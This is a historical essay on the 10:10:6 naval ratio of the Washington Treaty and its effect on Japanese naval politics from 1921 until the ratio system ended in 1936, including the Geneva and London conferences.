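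The attachés rarely complained that they had too little information to judge whether others were complying, since outsiders could watch a shipyard for the years it took to build a battleship. The exception was the remote Pacific islands that Japan held under the League mandate, where no foreign naval observer could go to watch the harbours. American officers, who had at first scorned the idea of inspection, gradually came to want it.

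### Reopening and ending the treaty

Article XXI provided two ways to reopen the terms. A country that believed a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security could call a conference at any time. The United States also had to arrange one as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years, to consider technical and scientific developments. That would have been after August 1931, shortly before the first replacement ships were due. Amendments required mutual agreement, so any of the five powers could veto a change to another's tonnage.

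Under Article XXII, a country at war could suspend the limits and most of its other obligations if it thought the war affected its naval security. The other countries would then consult, and if they could not agree on temporary changes, any of them could suspend their obligations too. The two exceptions were that a country could not turn condemned ships back into warships or seize a warship that its yards were building for a foreign customer. In 1914 Britain had seized two battleships ordered by the Ottoman Empire, the Agincourt and the Erin, both of which it now had to scrap. Salmond assumed that these wartime rules applied even to a war between two of the signatories. In his view the treaty was meant to save money in peacetime and did nothing directly to prevent a war.

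Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. Any of the five powers could end it on that date by giving notice at least two years earlier. Otherwise it would continue until two years after one of them gave notice. All five had to meet within a year of any notice, which left time to negotiate a successor before the limits lapsed.

The two-year notice period also gave some protection against a sudden build-up. The replacement schedule allowed three years between laying down a capital ship and completing it, so if a country gave notice and waited for the limits to expire before starting extra ships, its rivals would have had about five years' warning before the first one was ready.

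Under Article XXIII, notice from one country ended the treaty for all five. This gave Japan more leverage than its tonnage suggests, because by leaving it could also release the United States and Britain from limits that both wanted to keep. But Japan could not use the article to raise its own ceiling above 315,000 tons. That required the consent of the other four powers. If they refused, Japan could either keep its ceiling or end the limits on everyone, including the country it feared most.

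## Why the ratio was resented in Japan in the 1920s

Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio from the time of the conference. They complained that 60 percent was too little to defend Japan, that the published ratio placed their country below Britain and the United States, and that civilians and one admiral had overruled the navy's experts under foreign pressure. Outside the navy, the treaty was at first fairly popular. Japan made no open attempt to leave it in the 1920s, and according to 1914-1918-online, dissenters in the navy did not begin to challenge it until 1930.

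### The savings

Reports from the time do not support some later accounts that the Japanese public hated the ratio from the start. The Evening Post's *Japanese Budget* (1921) describes a "wail of protest" in January 1921 over a budget that gave half its money to the army and navy. When word spread in Tokyo that December that the government would accept Hughes's figure, a cable in Papers Past reported that the press welcomed the news and thought the 200 million yen saved on the navy could be better spent elsewhere. The National Interest quotes Takahashi, the prime minister, as telling the Diet that because of the conference "we can reduce military expenditures and have a little surplus".

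This evidence is limited, since the cable gives one correspondent's impression and Takahashi was defending his own policy. There was also some opposition, including from the group of peers who thought Japan had lost prestige. The public was proud of its navy, and schoolchildren had given money towards the Mutsu, but people could be proud of that ship and still be glad to stop paying for more like it.

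The savings were large. *Japanese preliminary defence budget* (Warshipsresearch, 2022) gives figures that the Dutch naval staff received from Tokyo in 1922, and Hansard (1925) records later figures that the British navy minister gave Parliament.

| Financial year | Naval budget (million yen) | Share of national spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | 499 | 32% |
| 1922–23, preliminary | 394 | 27% |
| 1925–26 | 227 | about 15% |
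| 1926–27, proposed | 239 | not given |

The naval budget fell by 55 percent in four years, though in 1925 the navy still took about twice as large a share of national spending as Britain's did. The treaty explains only part of the fall. In November 1921, before it accepted the ratio, the government had already cut the navy's request for 1922–23 from 479 million yen to 394 million. The finance minister said the cut would not affect the eight-eight fleet, but the Dutch doubted this. The army's budget fell too, although no treaty limited the army, and the earthquake of 1923 strained the government's finances. Still, Japan probably could not have more than halved its naval budget while building that fleet's sixteen capital ships.

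Some of these savings came from ending naval officers' careers. In July 1922 the Marlborough Express reported draft estimates that would remove 700 officers, 300 midshipmen, 3,000 petty officers and about 10,000 men. Two years later the navy had 72,831 officers and men on its active list, according to Hansard. If it had made all the cuts by then, it had lost about one man in six. Japan borrowed money to pay gratuities to those it discharged.

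The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. Asada traces the growth of opposition through Japanese naval records in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993) and in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer. He thinks the personnel cuts angered officers more than the loss of the ships did. He adds that three of the young officers involved in the murder of a prime minister in May 1932 came from the academy classes that had felt the cuts most. Three men are too few to prove much about the cause, but the cuts plausibly made resentment of the treaty personal for junior officers with poor prospects of promotion.

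### Was 60 percent too little?

The ratio allowed Japan 60 percent of American capital-ship tonnage, less than the 70 percent its navy considered necessary. But that standard compared only fleets, and Japan had accepted the lower figure in exchange for Article XIX, which froze Pacific bases.

Some American officers thought Japan had won the exchange. The 1922 article reprinted by Teaching American History calls the choice between 10:6 and 10:7 a "detail", and the argument over it "merely a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective. The article attacked the treaty, so it probably exaggerates Japan's cunning. Katō Tomosaburō had argued openly for the freeze on bases, and many of his officers cared a great deal about the difference between the two ratios.

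Some Japanese officers had a more serious doubt about the 70 percent rule, which assumed that the American fleet would hurry across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines and fight the decisive battle early. Katō Kanji was confident of this, and wrote that American strategy followed "the principle of the quick-and-decisive battle". Other officers asked what would happen if the United States held its fleet back until it had built overwhelming strength. A 70 percent ratio at the outbreak of war would then help Japan little more than a 60 percent ratio. The Fleet Faction had no good answer to this, and American planners did turn to a slower advance in the 1930s.

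The navy tried to make up for its shortage of battleships with submarines and night training. Between 1923 and 1925 Suetsugu, who had written Katō Kanji's protest at Washington, commanded a submarine squadron and worked out how large, fast submarines could wear down the American fleet on its voyage. Katō Kanji took command of Japan's main fleet in December 1926 and drilled it relentlessly at night. On a moonless night in August 1927, two collisions involving four of his warships caused 120 casualties. He told his commanders that they had to train even harder. He also said that the navy had put all its energies into such drills since accepting the 10:10:6 ratio, which encouraged the fleet to blame the treaty for risks that he had ordered it to take.

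### A number as a mark of rank

The ratio also added to an older grievance. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Japan had asked for a clause on racial equality in the covenant of the League of Nations. Most members of the commission drafting the covenant voted for it, but Wilson, the chairman, ruled that it needed unanimous support. Less than three years later, Japan negotiated with the Americans and the British again and got a three while they each got a five, a difference that newspaper readers could understand without knowing anything about naval tactics.

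Katō Kanji, who had claimed at Washington that Japan had a right to equality, used this argument most. His ally Ōsumi Mineo, who became vice-minister of the navy, called the Washington Conference "a most flagrant oppression" of Japan.

But in the 1920s the navy as a whole did not demand equality. In 1923 its committee on arms limitation began preparing for a second conference, which it expected to deal with cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Under Katō Kanji's influence, the committee recommended that Japan first ask for parity and then settle for 80 percent. The navy rejected this and kept to 70 percent. If officers had mainly wanted equal rank, they would hardly have turned down the higher figure. Status was probably a strong motive for Katō Kanji and his friends, while most other officers still judged the ratio by what they would need for a battle in the Pacific.

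The complaint about status was more dangerous to the treaty than the complaint about military weakness. A navy that thinks it is too weak might accept bases, submarines or a few more ships as compensation. Neither these nor a ratio of 70 percent would satisfy an officer who objected to Japan having a lower number at all.

### Who had the right to decide

The complaint about procedure had some basis. Prime Minister Hara Takashi chose Katō Tomosaburō to lead the delegation because he thought nobody else could restrain the navy's demands. Katō then overrode the officers who insisted on 70 percent. Admiral Yamamoto Eisuke, who later commanded the main fleet, blamed the navy's troubles on this "despotic" rule and said the Navy Ministry's leaders had come to resemble civilian desk officers.

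Naval officers in other countries had fared no better. Hughes had set aside his own navy's General Board, and the U.S. Naval Institute observes that diplomats at the conference reduced the admirals to "mere technical advisers". The Japanese officers did have an admiral as their chief delegate, but he made his decision without the usual consensus, so many of them regarded it as a breach of the rules and never accepted it.

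The charge of foreign pressure is harder to judge. The unfinished American ships were a form of pressure, because Japan knew that the United States could complete them if the talks failed. But Katō Tomosaburō would have had to consider American industry with or without a conference. Katō Kanji's conduct was also less consistent than his later complaints suggest. He apparently praised the treaty in public after he came home, and may have pressed for 70 percent at Washington partly because his chief wanted him to.

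This complaint changed how the navy prepared for negotiations. The 1923 committee began its report with the "lessons" of Washington, which were that Japan had to settle its position well in advance and persuade the other powers to recognise its demands before a conference opened. The navy also had to educate the public and never again face the Americans and the British together. Each of these steps would leave a future delegate less freedom to compromise than Katō Tomosaburō had at Washington.

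The committee also wanted the next conference to be held in the financial year 1928, when Japan would finish its current programme of smaller warships, and the Naval General Staff asked to speed the programme up. Hughes had used existing strength to set the ratio, and the staff had learned from this that a navy should have its ships ready before they are counted.

### How the opponents gained ground

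Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister in June 1922 and remained navy minister for nearly another year. He wanted to allow civilians to serve as navy minister and to place the Naval General Staff, which drew up the war plans, firmly under the minister. Katō Kanji, who had become vice-chief of the staff in May, opposed the reforms and soon had more influence than the staff's mild-mannered chief.

The navy and army general staffs agreed on a new Imperial National Defence Policy before they consulted Katō Tomosaburō, who was by then seriously ill and consented reluctantly. The policy, which the government adopted in February 1923, named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy of both services. The army had previously put Russia first. The policy cited American economic expansion in China and racial prejudice against Japanese immigrants, and predicted that "sooner or later a clash with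 our Empire will become inevitable".

The policy contradicted Katō Tomosaburō's reason for accepting the ratio, which was that Japan had to avoid a war with the United States. Japan adopted the policy six months before the treaty took effect in August 1923, the month Katō died. William Pratt, the American officer who had helped to design Hughes's plan, wrote to Nomura Kichisaburō that with Katō in charge, the two countries could have settled any misunderstanding amicably.

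According to a Japan Society review of one of his books, Asada considered Katō Tomosaburō the navy's last effective leader. After Katō died, the Naval General Staff and the Navy Ministry began to quarrel, and his successor as minister, Takarabe Takeshi, had much less authority. But Katō's death cannot explain everything, because the staff had pushed the new defence policy through while he was still both prime minister and navy minister. His illness and his failure to win over the staff, as he had his superiors and a small circle of aides, must have helped them do so.

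The United States gave the treaty's opponents more arguments when its Immigration Act of 1924 barred Japanese immigrants completely. *Japanese Carriers and Victory in the Pacific* quotes the American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote that a quota like those given to other countries would have admitted only 150 to 200 Japanese a year. He thought total exclusion deeply offended Japanese pride and discredited the policy of working with the West.

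The Immigration Act of 1924 probably hurt Japanese politicians who favoured co-operation more than it changed opinion in the navy. Japan's 1923 defence policy had predicted war and complained about the treatment of immigrants more than a year before Congress passed the Act. But the Act made the complaint about status more credible, because it ranked Japanese people below Europeans, just as critics said the treaty had ranked Japan's fleet.

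In 1925 Admiral Coontz led 56 American ships, including twelve battleships, on a cruise to Australia and New Zealand. Katō Kanji and his followers saw it as a full rehearsal for an attack across the Pacific. How many officers he convinced is unclear, but his argument depended on a large American fleet being able to cross the ocean, and the cruise showed that one could.

### The two factions at Geneva

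By the mid-1920s two loose groups had formed in the navy. The Treaty Faction included Nomura Kichisaburō, Hori Teikichi and Yamanashi Katsunoshin, who had all supported Katō Tomosaburō at Washington and then held posts in the Navy Ministry. They thought that a country's security depended on its economy and diplomacy as well as its ships. The Fleet Faction, led by Katō Kanji and Suetsugu, was strongest in the Naval General Staff and among officers at sea. Its members believed that the United States would fight Japan over China, and that Japan could win only with a strong fleet that was ready from the first day. They could also claim to be orthodox, since Katō Tomosaburō had abandoned the 70 percent rule and the eight-eight fleet.

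The Treaty Faction's control of the ministry was weaker than it looked. From 1924 to 1928 the vice-ministers were Abo Kiyokazu and then Ōsumi, both close to Katō Kanji. This mattered at Geneva in 1927, when the United States, Britain and Japan tried to limit cruisers and smaller warships.

The chief Japanese delegate was Saitō Makoto, an admiral and former navy minister. Katō Kanji had complained that civilians had overruled the experts, yet he wrote to Saitō beforehand to urge him not to go, arguing that it was undesirable for a great naval figure to lead the talks. He evidently feared that another admiral with political sense would compromise, as Katō Tomosaburō had. The navy also arranged for the vice-minister to send its instructions to the delegation's naval adviser, bypassing Saitō.

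Saitō treated 70 percent as a guide for negotiation. In July his adviser, Kobayashi Seizō, worked out a compromise with a British admiral. Japan would have 65 percent of the British or American tonnage in cruisers and destroyers, and each country would have 60,000 tons of submarines. Japan's overall share would have been 68.7 percent. These figures imply an American total of about 560,000 to 570,000 tons, so Japan would have been about 7,000 tons short of 70 percent, which is less than one large cruiser.

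Ōsumi rejected it at once, accusing the delegates of sacrificing Japan's "long-cherished desire" and warning that neither the cabinet nor the public was likely to accept such a treaty. No staff officer could have shown that Japan's defence depended on one cruiser, so 70 percent had evidently become a matter of principle for the Fleet Faction by 1927, even if it had begun as an estimate.

The Americans also made compromise harder. Their naval adviser, Hilary Jones, told the Japanese that if they refused 10:10:6 for the smaller ships, the United States would reach that ratio by building ships, "backed by its unlimited wealth". The conference broke down over a dispute between the Americans and the British about cruisers before the ratio became an open quarrel with Japan.

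### "A treaty to restrict the other parties"

Supporters of the treaty replied that the ratio held back the United States more than Japan. Writers usually attribute this argument to Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. He had served at the Japanese embassy in Washington and seen American industry. He is supposed to have said that the ratio worked very well for Japan because "it is a treaty to restrict the other parties". The quotation appears in Stephen Howarth's *The Fighting Ships of the Rising Sun* (1983), a later history of the Japanese navy.

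Yamamoto Isoroku's real views are hard to determine. A short biography published by MLIT, Japan's transport and tourism ministry, says that he did all he could to keep Japan from denouncing the treaty. But The National Interest quotes him as looking forward to a day when Britain and the United States would be "kowtowing to us", and as calling for rapid progress in naval aviation. He may have held both opinions, since an officer who expected aircraft to decide the next war had less reason to object to a limit on battleships.

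The navy's own papers support the argument better. After Geneva, the navy minister asked a committee under Nomura Kichisaburō to review policy. In its secret report of September 1928, which Asada found in the Japanese records, the committee judged the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" to Japan, both strategically and financially. It reasoned that because Japan was so much weaker than Britain and America, it was "to our advantage to keep them tied down" to 10:10:6, even though Japan had the lower number. The committee also thought that relations with the United States had greatly improved and that no existing dispute was serious enough to cause a war. A dissenting opinion attached to the report predicted war over the China market.

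The relative size of the two economies supports the committee's view. If each country had spent the same share of its income on a naval race, Japan would have ended up far below 60 percent of American strength.

But Katō Kanji could point to the ships that the treaty did not limit. By the end of the decade, Japan had 74 percent of American strength in these smaller classes and over 80 percent in the largest cruisers. Japan had exceeded 70 percent without a ratio, but only because Congress had chosen not to build more, and Jones had already warned what would happen if Congress changed its mind. The disagreement between the factions therefore depended largely on a guess about American politics. The Treaty Faction thought Japan needed a signed limit in case Congress decided to build, while the Fleet Faction doubted that the limit was worth what Japan gave up for it.

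The Nomura committee and the dissenters who expected war agreed that Japan should insist on 70 percent in cruisers, destroyers and submarines at the next negotiation. The committee called that ratio "absolutely necessary for the nation's defence" and ruled out any bargaining over it. It reasoned that Japan had accepted 60 percent in capital ships only in exchange for the freeze on Pacific bases, and so had never given up the 70 percent rule for other types of ship.

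## From the London treaty of 1930 to the end of the ratio in 1936

### Cruisers at Geneva and London

The Geneva conference of 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on what equality in cruisers meant. The Americans proposed 300,000 tons each, mostly in 25 large ships with 8-inch guns, which suited a navy with few bases and a wide ocean to cross. The British wanted 70 cruisers, about 560,000 tons in all, to guard the empire's trade routes, and would not accept equality if it meant cutting their own fleet. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, no president or prime minister had staked his prestige on the talks, and none tried to rescue them. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis, places the low point of Anglo-American relations just after the conference.

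The Wall Street crash of 1929 made savings on warships attractive again, and the five powers met in London on 21 January 1930. This time Britain settled for 339,000 tons of cruisers and the United States for 323,500, with more large ships for the Americans and more small ones for the British. Japan still had to agree. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the cabinet of Hamaguchi Osachi had decided in November 1929 to demand 70 percent of the American total in auxiliary ships (cruisers, destroyers and submarines), 70 percent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines, the amount Japan already had.

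The Americans wanted 60 percent. Senator David Reed of Pennsylvania and Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London, worked out a compromise by 13 March. The treaty text reproduced by NavWeaps gives these limits in tons, and the last column is calculated from them.

| | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns over 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
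| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

Japan's total was 1,290 tons short of 70 percent, less than the weight of one ordinary destroyer.

The gap was much larger in heavy cruisers, so Reed and Matsudaira delayed it. The United States was allowed eighteen of these ships but planned to complete only fifteen by 1935. It could not finish the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. At 10,000 tons each, the American ships would have reduced Japan's share as follows:

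| End of year | American heavy cruisers | Japan's share of the tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 15 | 72% |
| 1936 | 16 | 68% |
| 1937 | 17 | 64% |
| 1938 | 18 | 60% |

The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, after a conference in 1935. Japan would therefore enter that conference with more than 70 percent, and the United States could not complete its last two ships before the treaty expired. The treaty also stated that none of its terms would prejudice any country's position at the conference.

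A less generous provision let the United States replace each of its last three heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers. If it had replaced all three, its total would have risen to almost exactly Britain's, and Japan's overall share would have fallen to 67.8 percent. Japan would then have kept its 72 percent in heavy cruisers for as long as the limits lasted.

The powers also reduced their battle fleets. Britain gave up five capital ships, the United States three and Japan one, the Hiei, which it could keep for training. This left them with fifteen, fifteen and nine ships, so the ratio by number of ships was finally exactly 5:5:3.

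### Reading Tokyo's telegrams again

The British hosts were intercepting the delegations' telegrams. *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, by Webster, prints two Japanese examples from a file of 397 messages. Hori Teikichi, a leading member of the Treaty Faction, wrote the first at the Navy Ministry on 8 February. He said that the other powers' refusal to consider Japan's main demands "must be considered an insult", and that Britain and America planned to defeat Japan together, as they had at Washington. In a commentary published with Webster's work, Peter Mauch infers that even the treaty's supporters needed American concessions before they could overrule the Fleet Faction.

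The codebreakers did not finish this telegram until 14 March, the day after the compromise, so it cannot have influenced the terms. They were quicker with the second, which the delegates sent to Tokyo on 14 March. In it the delegates reported that the Americans had "practically recognised" an overall ratio of 70 percent, and that Japan would in the main keep at least that share in heavy cruisers until the next conference. They doubted that they could get more. The British could read this by 19 March, almost two weeks before Tokyo replied, and had little reason to offer more.

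### Why 69.75 percent caused a crisis

The result was worse for Japan, measured against its three demands, than the total suggests. Japan missed the first demand by a trivial amount, but the treaty held it to 60 percent in heavy cruisers, which both navies thought essential in battle. Its officers had resented that ratio since 1922. Japan also had to cut its submarine force by almost a third. Equality with the American submarine force was poor compensation, because Japan wanted its submarines to wear down an approaching battle fleet, and the number it needed for that did not depend on how many the Americans had.

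Katō Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, insisted that Japan's honour and safety required a clear 70 percent in cruisers. Hamaguchi thought a breakdown in the talks would lead to a naval race Japan could not win. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, hinted that Britain and the United States might sign without Japan. Admiral Suzuki Kantarō, who supported the treaty, said that "only the mediocre could clamour for 70 percent or nothing". Hamaguchi went to Emperor Hirohito, who told him to make every effort to conclude a treaty, and on 1 April the cabinet accepted the compromise. The delegates signed the treaty on 22 April.

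The argument then turned to the constitution. Under the constitution of 1889, the emperor commanded the armed forces and determined their peacetime size. The chiefs of staff advised him on command without going through the cabinet. Hamaguchi's government held that the size of the navy was a matter of budgets and treaties, on which the cabinet advised the emperor. The Naval General Staff replied that its ability to carry out its war plans depended on the size of the fleet. It argued that the cabinet had usurped the emperor's right of supreme command by overriding the chief of staff.

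The staff had some reason to complain about the procedure. An admiral had made the concession in 1921, but in 1930 the navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, was in London, and Hamaguchi, a civilian, was acting in his place. The vice-minister, Yamanashi Katsunoshin, stated the navy's objections at the cabinet meeting but had no vote. But Katō Kanji's conduct weakened his case, since according to the National Diet Library people thought he had at one point accepted the compromise. His doctrine would also have given one officer a veto over any naval treaty, whatever the cabinet and the Diet wanted.

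The opposition party, the Seiyūkai, joined the attack, although it hoped to form a cabinet and would then have been subject to the same veto. Fleet Admiral Tōgō, whose support had protected Katō Tomosaburō in 1921, now opposed the treaty, as the National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions favoring / opposing the conclusion* shows. Hamaguchi still had the support of Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen, and of much of the public.

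On 11 June the Auckland Star's *Admiral Resigns* (1930) reported from Tokyo that the emperor had accepted Katō Kanji's resignation and appointed Admiral Taniguchi Naomi in his place. This was a mild defeat for Katō, who had expected to go onto the reserve list but instead became a military councillor. He therefore stayed in the service and could take part when senior officers reviewed the treaty. The navy also asked for about 500 million yen to make up for what it had lost, a large request to a government that had signed the treaty partly to save money.

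Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930, and Takarabe, its chief supporter in the navy, resigned immediately afterwards. The Otago Daily Times' *Ratification by Japan* (1930) took this as confirmation that Katō Kanji's supporters had agreed to drop their opposition only if Takarabe resigned. Katō, the treaty's chief opponent in the navy, also lost his post over it.

On 14 November Sagoya Tomeo, a young right-winger angry about the supposed usurpation, shot Hamaguchi. The National Diet Library's *Shooting of Prime Minister HAMAGUCHI Osachi* describes how the Seiyūkai then demanded that the wounded prime minister appear in the Diet and boycotted the budget debate until he did. He came despite his failing health, resigned in April 1931 and died of his wounds that August. The crisis did not change the number of ships, but a politician who signed another naval treaty now risked being accused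 of disloyalty to the emperor, and perhaps being shot.

### Yardley's book

Herbert Yardley, whose bureau had read Japan's telegrams during the Washington conference, lost his job in 1929 when the State Department stopped paying for the bureau's work. The usual explanation, according to the U.S. Defense Department's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, is that Stimson thought the work unethical. Yardley needed money and wrote *The American Black Chamber*, published on 1 June 1931. It sold 17,000 copies in the United States and almost twice as many in Japan, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Edward Snowden's Forgotten Predecessor*. The Japanese government bought more than a hundred copies, according to Bunk, a history website. It had also secretly paid Yardley $7,000 and could not complain of betrayal without admitting the payment.

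The treaty's opponents welcomed the book as evidence that the Americans had cheated. It showed Japanese readers that Hughes's government had read Tokyo's fallback position during the talks. But the telegrams also showed that Tokyo had been ready to accept 60 percent, which was inconvenient for Katō Kanji.

The book appeared after the London treaty had already split the Japanese navy, and less than four months before the Japanese army's actions caused a larger dispute with the United States. It probably made an existing dispute more bitter and changed few minds. But it damaged the idea of negotiation, because a delegate who came home with less than he had asked for could now expect people to suspect that foreigners had read his instructions.

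### Manchuria and the purge

In September 1931 Japanese army officers began to seize Manchuria without their government's approval. The League of Nations condemned the conquest, and in 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League. Katō Tomosaburō had accepted the ratio on the assumption that diplomacy would keep Japan out of a war with the United States. The army undermined that assumption by making its own foreign policy in China, and the cabinet could not stop it.

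In May 1932 young naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. Two years earlier, as leader of the Seiyūkai, he had attacked the government over the right of supreme command.

The Fleet Faction took over the navy in the same years. Ōsumi Mineo, who had blocked the Geneva compromise as vice-minister, returned as navy minister in January 1933. He moved leading members of the Treaty Faction onto the reserve list, including Yamanashi and Taniguchi in 1933 and Hori at the end of 1934. In October 1933 the Naval General Staff also replaced the ministry as the main authority over the size of the fleet. It had lost the argument over that authority to Hamaguchi in 1930.

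The removals mattered more than the ratio's unpopularity. The economic case for the Washington limits, which a navy committee had accepted in 1928, had not changed, but few of the senior officers who agreed with it were still in posts where they could argue for it.

Meanwhile, President Franklin Roosevelt assigned nearly a quarter of a billion dollars to warships in 1933, and the next year Congress authorised more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years. This would bring the American fleet up to its treaty limits. The officers in charge of Japan's navy could see that their relative strength would shrink every year toward the treaty ratio.

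### The demand for one ceiling

Britain, the United States and Japan held preliminary talks in London from October to December 1934. Japan sent Yamamoto Isoroku, by then a rear admiral, to join Matsudaira and ask for a common upper limit on tonnage for every major navy. On his way through the United States, Yamamoto announced that Japan meant to end the Washington treaty. Matsudaira told the British foreign secretary not to take this too literally. The American delegate Davis reported Matsudaira's assurance that Japan would end the treaty only if the talks failed.

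Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice to end the Washington treaty, which would have spared it the blame, but none agreed. The Privy Council approved the notice on 19 December 1934, according to the title of the resolution in JACAR's *Abolition notification of the Naval arms limitation treaty* (1934). The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported that high naval authorities in Tokyo "joyfully" sent the news by wireless to every squadron and base.

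On 29 December Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, delivered the notice that would end the treaty two years later. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he explained that Japan wanted the "discontinuance of the ratio system" and the abolition or strict limitation of "aggressive" warships. He denied that Japan intended to enlarge its navy. The Australian Press Association reported that he offered to scrap half of Japan's fleet if the United States and Britain would accept the same ceiling. Since Japan's fleet was at 60 percent of American strength, the ceiling would have been 30 percent, and the Americans and British would each have had to scrap 70 percent of their fleets while Japan scrapped half of its own.

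Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, predicted in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that Japan would look for a compromise once America had built up to its limits. He thought Japan's naval policy rested on a belief that America would never do so. He also pointed out that the Japanese army and navy already took about 47 percent of the budget and that the national debt was approaching a year's national income. Katō Tomosaburō had reasoned about the finances in much the same way in 1921. But Grew warned in the same dispatch that the armed forces were capable of overriding the government, and this warning proved more accurate than his prediction.

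### Equal fleets and equal security

The second London conference opened on 9 December 1935. The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Nagano Osami, set out the plan in a statement reprinted in Papers Past's *Isolation*. No navy would exceed a common total, fixed as low as possible. Within that total, common limits would apply to the tonnage and number of capital ships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which Nagano called offensive. He would have preferred to abolish carriers. Light cruisers and smaller vessels, which he called defensive, would share a single limit, and a country could give up heavy cruisers to have more of these lighter ships. He would consider further adjustments for a country with special needs, but none that threatened another.

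The plan rested on a serious argument that every country would be safe if each navy was strong enough to defend its home waters but too weak to attack abroad. Under a ratio, the country with the higher number was guaranteed security, while the other had to trust it.

Lord Monsell, the British navy minister, replied that naval strength depended on how far ships were from their bases as well as how many there were. A country with worldwide responsibilities had to divide its fleet and guard its sea routes, while Japan could keep its whole navy near home. Cordell Hull, now the American secretary of state, had already made the distinction that both governments relied on. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) accepted equality in national security but rejected equality of armaments for countries with different defensive needs.

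The disagreement becomes clearer if we combine Lanchester's square law with the rule that a fleet loses 10 percent of its strength for every 1,000 nautical miles it sails. If both fleets have 100 ships, an American fleet sailing from Hawaii to the Philippines arrives with the strength of 55, and Japan wins with 84 left. At the treaty ratio, Japan would have had 60 ships and won the same battle with 24 left. With equal fleets, a Japanese attack on Hawaii, about 3,400 miles away, arrives with the strength of 66 ships and loses, leaving the Americans with 75.

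Equal fleets would therefore have protected both home territories, as Nagano claimed, but they would also have given Japan overwhelming superiority over everything in between, including the Philippines, Hong Kong and the sea routes to China. By security, Nagano meant a country's ability to defend its own shores, while Monsell and Hull also included possessions and trade thousands of miles away, which Japan was much better placed to threaten than Britain and the United States were to protect.

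On the narrower question of Japan's defence, the British and Americans had the better case. Japanese officers had long called 70 percent adequate for defence, and in the 1920s their own arms-limitation committee had declined to ask for parity. Grew noticed that Japanese newspapers insisted the country could not defend itself without parity while boasting that its navy could easily beat the American one. Nagano's list of offensive weapons also conveniently omitted the submarine, as conference observers remarked in Papers Past's *Impasse Reached*.

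But the British and Americans were selective in applying their principle that a fleet should match a country's defensive needs. By that principle, Britain, with the larger empire, should have had a bigger navy than the United States. The Americans had demanded equality with Britain since 1916, largely as a matter of status, and had got it. When Japan asked for the same thing, the British and Americans said equality was unsound, and the Japanese delegates could see the inconsistency whether or not they were right about strategy.

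### The walkout and the last year

The conference spent five of its first ten committee meetings on the Japanese plan, and no other country supported it. According to a report in Papers Past, the Irish delegate took no side but observed that if every power could build up to the common limit, the Irish Free State had the same theoretical right. In Tokyo, the navy and the foreign ministry disagreed about what to do next, according to telegrams listed by the U.S. State Department. The navy prevailed, and Nagano withdrew from the conference on 15 January 1936.

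A Japanese spokesman quoted in Papers Past's *Japan Withdraws* blamed the other countries' refusal to concede equality and said, "We don't want and don't mean to build up" to the level of their fleets. By his account, Japan had broken up the conference for a right it did not plan to use. He left out that the navy had begun work in 1934 on the designs that became the Yamato class, battleships far larger than the treaties allowed. Six weeks after the walkout, army rebels in Tokyo murdered Saitō Makoto, who had led the delegation at Geneva, and Takahashi Korekiyo, who had welcomed the savings of 1922. They also badly wounded Suzuki. Their manifesto listed the London treaty of 1930 among the violations of the emperor's right of supreme command.

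Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936. It limited the size and guns of individual ships but did not limit the total size of fleets or set a ratio between them, because a ceiling that did not bind Japan was of little use to Britain and the United States. The treaty reduced the maximum gun size from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 inches if Japan did not accept the smaller size by April 1937.

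Japan observed the 1930 treaty's formalities almost until it expired. When Britain used a clause of the treaty to keep five light cruisers it was due to scrap, Saito notified Washington that Japan would keep one too, the 3,120-ton Tsushima. The Washington and London limits expired on 31 December 1936.

### Cause or occasion

Japan gave the ratio as its reason for the break, and men like Katō Kanji had sincerely objected to it for fifteen years. But Japan's demand grew while its treaty position was improving. It had asked for 70 percent in 1921, 1927 and 1930, and at London it fell short of that overall by less than the weight of one destroyer. Four years later it would accept nothing below equality. The limits had not become harsher, but Japan's position in China, the pace of American building and the people who ran the Japanese navy had changed.

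A higher ratio for Japan at Washington would probably not have saved the arrangement. With 70 percent, the moderate officers would have had an easier time in the 1920s, and Hamaguchi might have lived. But Japan would still have had less than parity, and the army would still have wanted Manchuria. In a 1934 statement quoted in Papers Past, the Japanese War Office claimed that every concession to Britain and America at a naval conference had encouraged resistance in China and forced Japan to send troops there. This is doubtful, but it shows that army leaders had come to value naval equality as a way to keep other countries out of East Asia. No adjustment of tonnage could have satisfied that aim unless the United States gave up the interests its fleet was there to protect.

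The American and British governments had also become less attached to the system. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, did not commit their prestige to the second London conference, and that by then public spending, even on warships, looked like a remedy for the depression. All three countries had their own reasons for wanting to stop building in 1921, but by 1936 they wanted it much less.

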